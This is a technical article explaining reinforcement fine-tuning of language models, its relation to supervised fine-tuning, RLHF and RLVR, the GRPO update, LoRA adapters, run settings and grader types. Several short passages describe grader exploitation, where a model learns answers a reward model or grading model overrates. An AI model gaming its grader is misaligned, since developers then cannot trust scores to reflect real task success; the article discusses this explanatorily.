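# Reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, compared with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

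## Reinforcement fine-tuning and the two methods it is compared with

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a trained language model to a particular task. The model answers prompts from the task, a grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader is often a short program that compares the answer with a known correct one, but it can also be a second language model given written grading instructions.

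RFT is a form of post-training, which covers all training of a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. It is usually compared with two older forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers that somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Much of the interest in RFT comes from the hope that a model will learn more from a small set of examples if its answers are scored with a marking scheme than if it is trained on finished answers. When this works, and what the drawbacks are, depends on what each method optimizes.

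### One task under three objectives

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. It replies to a user by sampling from this distribution, which post-training changes.

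OpenAI's developer guide to RFT contains a small task that works for all three methods. Customers of Copernicus, a fictional software company, send in questions about its short security policy. The model must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a brief explanation grounded in the policy. One customer asks whether data is encrypted in transit. A hasty reader would answer "yes" because the policy mentions encryption, but it does so only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review".

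To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model chooses among only three answers. It gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, a confident yes 70% and a flat no 10%.

**Supervised fine-tuning** needs a demonstration, here the full label and explanation as a competent employee would write them. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

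Minimizing this loss makes the given answers as probable as possible. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so the model learns the answer token by token. If the employee's text is the answer to which the model gives a 20% probability, the loss starts at about 1.6 and falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The formula doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones, so a correct explanation in different words counts as a miss, just as the confident yes does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors can compound once the model's situation differs from those in the demonstrations.

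**RLHF** starts from the observation that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. An annotator sees two replies to the encryption question and picks the better. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depend only on the gap between two hidden quality scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

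Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. Developers fit a neural network $r_\phi$, the reward model, to many such comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on it:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

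The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on text resembling what its annotators compared. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established this recipe with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. The recipe's weakness is that the reward model can learn the annotators' mistakes. In the Copernicus task, if annotators skim the policy and like the confident yes, the reward model will learn to give it a high score.

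Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. They began from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best distribution is the starting one, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward; the sign $\propto$ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. Solving the equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which is all the Bradley–Terry model requires. What remains is an ordinary loss on pairs. With $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how many times likelier an answer has become since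 the start, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Training raises the preferred answer, relative to where it started, above the rejected one. The model does not have to generate anything during training.

**Reinforcement fine-tuning** replaces the learned reward with a grader $g$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\big].$$

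The objective is to maximize the average score of the model's own answers. The current version of the model generates these answers, an approach called on-policy training, and any answer can earn credit regardless of its wording. Each Copernicus training record still contains a reference label and a reference explanation, but only the grader uses them, and the model is never trained to copy them.

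Half the score from OpenAI's grader for this task depends on whether the label matches exactly, and half depends on the explanation, which another language model scores from 0 to 1. The explanation scores for all three answers come from the guide's marking examples. The percentages below are calculated from the assumed starting probabilities using the exact solution above, with the grader's score in place of $r$.

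| Answer | Label | Explanation | Total score | Start | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review: stored data is encrypted, transit unconfirmed | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 35.2% | 84.5% |
| Yes: encrypted in storage and in transit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 70% | 58.3% | 14.7% |
| No: not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 10% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The last two columns include a drift penalty, which the bare RFT objective omits but many runs use. With a heavy penalty, the wrong answer remains the most likely even at the optimum. With a light one, the average score rises from 0.375 to 0.88. The starting probabilities matter as much as the scores, because the solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a function of its score. An answer that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, whatever its score. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement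 Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a newsletter post from the week of OpenAI's first announcement, made the same point informally, describing RFT as turning behaviours that work only sparingly in the original model into robust ones.

SFT and RFT are closer than their formulas look. Jiang and colleagues set out an identity, here with the sign turned so that both sides describe an improvement:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

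The left side is the SFT step towards a demonstration $y^*$. The right side is a reinforcement learning step whose grader gives zero to everything except a word-for-word match, which it scores at one divided by the model's current probability of producing it. The score would be 5 for the 20% answer and very large for a demonstration with a very low probability. SFT therefore pulls the model hardest towards text it is unlikely to produce, whereas an RFT grader doesn't divide by this probability and scores answers the model already produces.

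### Where the name comes from

Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance Research coined "reinforced fine-tuning" in *ReFT* (2024). They criticized SFT because mathematics datasets usually contain one worked solution per question, although many valid ones exist. ReFT begins with a few passes of SFT on those solutions as a warm-up, then switches to reinforcement learning on the same questions. The model writes its own solutions, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. On datasets with numerical answers, a wrong number gets 0.1, so that the model has some signal early on, and a solution with no extractable answer gets 0.

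OpenAI announced "reinforcement fine-tuning" on December 6, 2024, as a research programme for selected organizations. TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models* quotes the announcement as promising expert models from "very little training data". OpenAI's summary of the launch gave a narrower scope, recommending the method for tasks with a "correct" answer that is easy to grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reported that the company opened the service to verified organizations in May 2025 on its o4-mini model. OpenAI is now winding the service down.

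ReFT and OpenAI's RFT have similar names but start from different models. ReFT uses worked solutions to teach a model to reason at length when it has little ability to do so, while OpenAI's method specializes a model that already reasons. *OpenRFT* (2024), an early open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's method, stresses this difference because ReFT's warm-up needs training data with reasoning steps, and a typical RFT dataset has only questions and answers. In the *OpenRFT* experiments, ReFT could not be applied directly to such data.

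### RFT and RLVR

Research papers more often use the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly released family of models, introduced the term about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It kept the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method was nearly called "RL with ground truth rewards". The team chose "verifiable" because some tasks have no single true answer to compare with. For example, many different programs can pass the same unit test.

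RLVR has the same learning principle as RFT. Interconnects called the *Tulu 3* method "extremely similar" to OpenAI's, with an identical data format and type of optimizer, but it was judging from the outside, before OpenAI had published much detail. The terms differ mostly in who uses them and for what. RLVR usually refers to a stage in building a general model. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that the big laboratory runs use more than 10,000 graphics processors for weeks and span about a million training environments; one recent model, Beam, went through over 100 million sampled answers. RFT usually refers to later training by a customer or a small team, with one task and one grader.

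The line between RFT and RLVR is not sharp. The *Tulu 3* run used about 30,000 prompts and took 65 hours on eight processors for the smallest model, which is closer to a customer's job than to Beam. RFT also allows a wider range of scoring: a strict RLVR check returns right or wrong, while an RFT grader may award 0.25 for a half-right explanation. Results from one literature therefore bear on the other, but with some caution, since an improvement in a general model's mathematics may not carry over to a company with forty policy questions.

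### Two sources of confusion

Before OpenAI's announcement, the abbreviation "RFT" in papers commonly meant rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They took a model that had already gone through SFT on school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training question, discarded the wrong ones and the near-duplicates, and ran SFT on the rest together with the original data. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, but only about 5 of those were distinct. The number of distinct solutions determined how much the method helped.

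Usage has not settled since. *Agent Q* (2024) applies "reinforced fine-tuning (RFT)" to this kind of filtering followed by SFT. The documentation for SWIFT, a widely available training toolkit, groups rejection sampling, distillation from a larger model and on-policy reinforcement learning under the heading *Reinforced Fine-Tuning*. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) extends the term to DPO-like methods, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) still expand RFT as "rejection fine-tuning". A reader who finds "RFT beats SFT" in an abstract has to check which method "RFT" means.

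The two methods overlap mathematically because, if the grader gives only 1 or 0, a plain reinforcement learning step on freshly sampled answers points in the same direction as an SFT step on the accepted ones. However, Yuan and colleagues sampled once, from a frozen model, and then trained on a fixed dataset, while RFT samples again as the model changes. RFT algorithms also usually learn from failures, by making answers with below-average scores less likely, whereas rejection sampling discards them.

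RFT and RLHF very often use the same algorithm. They differ in whether the score comes from a grader built for the task (RFT) or a network fitted to people's comparisons (RLHF). InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Luong and colleagues used PPO for ReFT, and *Tulu 3* used it with a reward model in one set of experiments and with a checking function in another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, also works with scores from any source.

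A single run can use both sources of reward. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Mixing the two on the same problem is less promising. When *Tulu 3* added reward-model scores to the correctness check on school mathematics, the results were noisier and worse than with the check alone.

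### When the grader is a language model

The Copernicus grader draws on both sources. A string comparison scores the label, and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scores the explanation. OpenAI's guide gives GPT-4o the full policy, a reference answer, some graded examples and a rubric with five levels from 0 to 1.

*Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey published the month after the preview, described the grader as "likely analogous to a reward model", since both turn text into a single number. The survey was based on sparse information and also included the assumption that users would supply preference data, which the records in OpenAI's later guide do not contain. The comparison is fair for language-model graders, though. How GPT-4o judges explanations depends partly on its own post-training, and a model in training can discover kinds of answer that GPT-4o overrates, as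 happens with reward models.

Both RFT and preference training can use rubrics, so a rubric alone does not distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues mention methods in which a language model follows a written rubric to label preference data in place of human annotators. In the Copernicus task, by contrast, training directly maximizes the rubric mark, and the developer can read and rewrite the criteria. The whole Copernicus job therefore counts as RFT, although only the label half would count as RLVR in the strict sense.

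Rubrics suit some tasks better than others. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* calls for a clear task with verifiable answers, and the main guide calls for one where expert graders agree on the ideal output. Lambert's example of a job for a reward model is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where clarity and helpfulness are matters of taste and there is no definitive answer. The encryption question is much closer to having a definitive answer, since anyone can check whether the policy mentions data in transit.

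## How a training run works, step by step

An RFT run repeats the cycle of answering, grading and adjusting many times. In each round, the software draws a batch of prompts, and the current model writes several answers to each. Before updating the model, the algorithm converts the grader's scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than expected. At intervals, the software also grades answers to separate validation prompts and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

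OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which contains the Copernicus task, includes the log of step 10 of 20 from a real job. In that step, the model wrote about 500 answers, averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each, and GPT-4o graded them. The average score was 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.68 on the validation prompts. The step took just over 12 minutes, so 20 like it would take about four hours.

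Most of these steps are routine. The hard part is using a score, a single number for a whole finished text, to work out which way to adjust billions of parameters.

### From scores to a gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the RFT objective is the average score over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, g(x,y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which the average score rises fastest. The grader's scores don't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

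$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y g(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because the sum is not an average over the model's answers. The chain rule gives a way out. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, g(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

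This is an average over the model's own answers, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The result is called the policy gradient. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. The formula depends on the grader only through its output, so the grader can be a string comparison, a unit test or a call to another model.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score gives every token the same weight. If a correct solution contains a mistaken step, the update reinforces that step too. Training comes to favor helpful tokens only over many samples, because they appear more often in good answers than in bad ones.

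In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. The confident yes in the Copernicus task scores 0.25, so the raw update makes it more likely every time the model samples it, which at the start is 70% of the time. On average this comes right, because the correct answer gets four times the push, but a small sample may not contain a correct answer. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every score. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, gives the short proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged:

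$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Each answer's advantage is its score minus a baseline, here the average score of 0.375. This gives +0.625 for the correct answer, −0.125 for the confident yes and −0.375 for the flat no. The confident yes now becomes less likely each time it appears.

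An experiment by Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, suggests how much the noise can matter. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem, sampling one answer per update and using no baseline. The models learned to solve the problem every time when a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Training failed when the scores were 0 and −1 instead, and accuracy on other problems mostly kept falling. The second scheme subtracts 1 from every score in the first, which leaves the average gradient the same but makes the individual updates very different. Under the second scheme, a right answer gives a gradient of zero, and a wrong one becomes less likely without the update favouring the right answer over any other. This is probably why the runs failed.

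### Comparing answers within a group

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict from each token onward what the final score will be. That gives every token its own advantage, but the value model is usually as large as the language model and takes up memory. GRPO, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, dispenses with it. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

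$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and gets three right, with each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} = 0.484$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484 = +1.29$, and each wrong one gets $-0.375/0.484 = -0.77$. The three positive advantages sum to 3.87 and the five negative ones to −3.87. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so raising one answer means lowering others.

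A model with a single parameter $z$ is enough to follow the update to the end. Let $\sigma(z)$ be its probability of answering correctly, starting at 37.5%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is then 0.625 for a correct answer and −0.375 for a wrong one. Averaging advantage times gradient over the eight answers gives

$$\frac{3\times 1.29\times 0.625 \;+\; 5\times(-0.77)\times(-0.375)}{8} \approx 0.484.$$

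With a step size of 0.5, $z$ rises by 0.242 and the probability of a correct answer rises from 37.5% to 43.3%. About five eighths of the increase in $z$ comes from reinforcing the correct answers, and the rest comes from discouraging the wrong ones.

The advantages change a lot with the number of correct answers:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum of positive advantages |
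|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A lone success gets the largest push of any single answer, but the total push across all the answers is largest when half of them are correct. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives the second result for right-or-wrong scores in general.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Lambert points out in his textbook that omitting it reduces the weight of prompts where only one answer in many succeeds, and these may be the most valuable ones. In the example, a group with one success in eight has 66% of the total push of a group where half the answers succeed if the division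 is kept, and 44% if it is omitted.

### Keeping each update small

Sampling answers is expensive, so the software commonly takes between one and four gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and it takes over PPO's way of limiting that ratio. The full objective is

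$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. On the first gradient step every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. In the one-parameter example, the correct answers stop pushing once their probability passes 45%, which is 1.2 times 37.5%. The wrong answers stop once their probability drops below 50%, which is 0.8 times 62.5%. Clipping only cuts off movement in the intended direction. If an update for other prompts has made a correct answer less likely, its gradient stays in force and can undo the damage.

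The last term is the optional drift penalty. Its reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen, whereas $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch. With verifiable rewards, developers often shrink the penalty or drop it because, as Lambert explains, a correctness check leaves less to exploit than a reward model does. That argument is weaker for a grader like the Copernicus one, since another model assigns half of its score. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory that the frozen copy would occupy.

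Later variants mostly alter details of this formula:

- GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, because the ratios of single tokens can be erratic in long answers and in very large models.
- CISPO limits how much the ratio can amplify a token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero. Ordinary clipping can drop a rare token on which the whole solution depends.
- DAPO, among other changes, gives every token in the batch equal weight. Standard GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a four-token answer counts for more than one in a seven-token answer.

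### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, except for any drift penalty. This happens when all the answers are wrong and also when all are right. With a right-or-wrong grader and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

the complement of a formula in *Stable-MM-R1* (2026). Some values:

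| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model succeeds 1% of the time, more than nine out of ten groups of eight attempts are wasted, and if it never succeeds, every group is wasted, however large. This is why OpenAI says a model needs some success at the task before RFT can help. The company advises measuring the model's scores first and not using RFT if they are at the minimum or maximum.

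A group of answers can produce an update even if none of them is correct, as long as their scores differ. The Copernicus grader gives the confident yes 0.25 and the flat no 0, so a group containing only these two kinds of answer moves the model towards the confident yes, even though it is wrong. Partial credit gets training started, but it can also steer the model towards the second-best answer.

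The rule also looks less strict across a whole dataset than on one prompt. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. Their measured accuracy on these problems rose from 0–2% to 59–74%. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 32 problems with one answer each contains at least one correct answer about 28% of the time, and what the model learns from it can carry over to other problems. Part of the rise probably came from learning the answer format, since models already trained to follow instructions should get more than 2% of grade-school problems right if they state the answer in the form the checker expects.

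Training on very hard prompts can lower a model's test accuracy even when it learns to solve them. In the one-problem runs, Hu and colleagues also tried problems that the model initially solved less than 5% of the time. The model learned to solve them in about 400 updates, compared with about 200 for easier problems, but its accuracy on the test problems first rose and then collapsed to below its starting level. Using GRPO's advantage prevented the collapse in some runs but not in others. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

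Developers therefore often filter their prompts. For *TUDUM* (2026), a project to make the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 reason in Turkish, the developers removed 1,652 questions that the model always failed and 531 that it always solved, leaving 2,339, just over half. But a filter applied before training goes out of date. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that as the model comes to solve more of the prompts every time, fewer groups contribute to each update and the gradient gets noisier. DAPO deals with this during the run by detecting groups with equal scores and sampling again, which requires generating more responses. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which gets a learning signal from the model's uncertainty about each token when the scores are all equal.

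### The update beside SFT's

SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RFT all change the model through the same quantity, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. They differ in which answers they use and how they weight them:

| Method | Answers used | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written in advance | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Sampled from the model, often once before training | 1 if accepted, 0 if rejected |
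| RFT with GRPO | Sampled from the current model | The advantage, positive or negative |

For the prompt with eight answers, SFT would ignore all eight and raise the probability of every token in the demonstration, including its incidental phrasing. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would train on the three correct answers and discard the other five. RFT uses all eight, giving the correct ones a weight of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. SFT has the advantage when the model never samples a correct solution but somebody can write one for it to train on.

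Xie and colleagues provide some evidence of how much comparing answers within a group adds. In their simplest setup, they sampled one answer per prompt and weighted it by its raw score of 1 or 0. Apart from a slight drift penalty, this amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh answers at every step. It raised test accuracy on GSM8K by 44 to 60 percentage points. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the gains were 18, 5 and 0 points. When they replaced the raw score with GRPO's advantage, while still training on one answer per prompt, accuracy rose by a further 3 to 10 points on GSM8K and 0 to 4 on MATH.

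Most of the improvement in these experiments therefore came from the models' own correct answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on incorrect answers, because GRPO's advantage also changes the weight of the correct ones. It also covers only small models and mathematics. RFT requires some initial success, but that evidently isn't sufficient, since the model OLMo solved 19% of the MATH test problems both before and after training, with or without the advantage.

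### What makes a run expensive

SFT can process all the tokens of a demonstration in parallel, because the text already exists. RFT has to generate its answers first, one token after another. In OpenAI's sample log, one step used about 1.7 million tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o read and wrote about 190,000 more to grade the results. Sampling took 31% of the time, training 55% and validation 14%.

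According to Lambert's textbook, generating answers becomes a far stronger bottleneck when each one needs 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more, and a single very long answer can leave most of the processors idle until it finishes. Large runs therefore generate answers and train the model at the same time, on separate processors. The answers then come from a slightly older version of the model, and a further correction ratio, with an upper limit such as 2, compensates for the mismatch.

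Graders also add delays, though a string comparison takes almost no time. In the sample log, GPT-4o grading calls during training averaged 2.7 seconds. The service runs only a limited number of grading calls in parallel, so a slow model grader or slow test code lengthens the whole job.

Memory is the other constraint. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites a figure of over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory for updating all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. A value model or a frozen reference model needs additional memory.

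### Why small adapters often suffice

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves most of this memory. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where $r$ is the rank. $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

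Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and MATH, followed by a larger run with a Qwen model of similar size on harder problems. In SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The proposed explanation is that a score in reinforcement learning carries very little information. At one bit per answer, the MATH run supplied about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters.

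The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The adapters need to cover the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, because adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even with a similar number of parameters. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the result, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a case in which LoRA-based reinforcement learning substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

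A larger adapter can make training less stable. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that LoRA under GRPO was broadly stable at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank increased. DoRA and QuanTA, which are more structured adapters, stayed stable over a wider range of settings and were competitive with full fine-tuning while updating less than 0.6% of the parameters. Thinking Machines Lab saw almost identical training at different ranks, but it chose the best learning rate for each rank, which may explain some of the disagreement. Starting with a low rank is consistent with both results.

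### Settings, and when to stop

Runs differ greatly in scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers. The job in OpenAI's log would have produced around 10,000.

A larger **group size** can reduce the number of updates but require more answers in total. In the one-problem runs of Hu and colleagues, sampling four answers per update instead of one cut the updates a Llama model needed from about 200 to about 100, but doubled the total number of answers and didn't improve test accuracy. On full datasets, Xie and colleagues found that going from 1 to 64 answers per prompt raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 points. With 256 answers per step, 32 prompts with 8 answers each beat 256 prompts with one answer each by 1 to 16 points across all six combinations of model and dataset. They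 also found that computing the group's average from one fresh answer and seven stored from earlier rounds worked about as well as sampling eight fresh ones.

**The learning rate** has to change with the batch size. Xie and colleagues used one in a million, a typical value for updating all the parameters. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that with 8 answers per prompt, batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts followed roughly the same learning curve if the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, so four times as many prompts would need twice the learning rate. Enlarging the batch without changing the learning rate slowed progress.

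**The length cap** limits how many tokens a response may have. A low cap saves time but cuts off reasoning before it reaches an answer, and a truncated response usually earns no reward or a penalty. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), raising the cap from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to better final performance, given enough compute. A short pilot run could therefore favour a cap that is too low.

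The validation score is the best guide to **the number of steps**. Training scores from different steps are not directly comparable, because each step uses different prompts. OpenAI's service saves a checkpoint at every validation and keeps the three with the highest average validation scores. These averages can be rough. The token counts in the sample log imply that the 0.68 came from only 20 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 0.1, so a checkpoint that scores 0.68 may be no better than one that scores 0.60. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. A final test on prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint gives a fairer estimate. OpenAI also recommends reading a sample of the answers before deployment, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will have a high validation score too.

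## Graders: how answers are scored and how scoring goes wrong

The grader's score is the training algorithm's only information about what the developer wants, so the model learns from the grader's mistakes as readily as from its correct judgements.

### The main types

The simplest grader checks for an exact match and returns 1 or 0. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the scoring tools in its RFT service, lists this as a string check. If the reference is "yes", the answer "yes" scores 1 and "Yes" scores 0. The only option that ignores capitalization checks whether the answer contains the reference, so "Yes, but only for stored data" would also score 1.

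Text similarity graders give credit for overlapping characters or words. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example on medical cases, began with a grader that relied mostly on such overlap. The grader gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 against the reference "gall stone ileus", the same condition, and gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. Text similarity allows for spelling differences but doesn't measure whether two similar phrases mean the same thing.

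A code grader can run tests. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the grader might run the function on ten lists and return the share it sorts correctly, so eight successes score 0.8. If all ten lists are short, a function that fails only on long ones still scores 1. In OpenAI's service, grading code must finish within two minutes and has no network access. If the grading code crashes, the answer scores 0, so a bug in the grader can look like a wrong answer on the reward curve.

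When code can't judge an answer well enough, a second language model can grade it. The model receives scoring instructions, the answer and usually a reference answer, and returns a number. In a small example from the documentation, it gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a somewhat similar meaning and 0 for anything else.

A formula can combine several graders. For a task that extracts contact details, OpenAI averages a text similarity score for the name and an exact-match score for the email address. A misspelt name lowers the result only slightly, but an answer with the wrong address can't score above 0.5.

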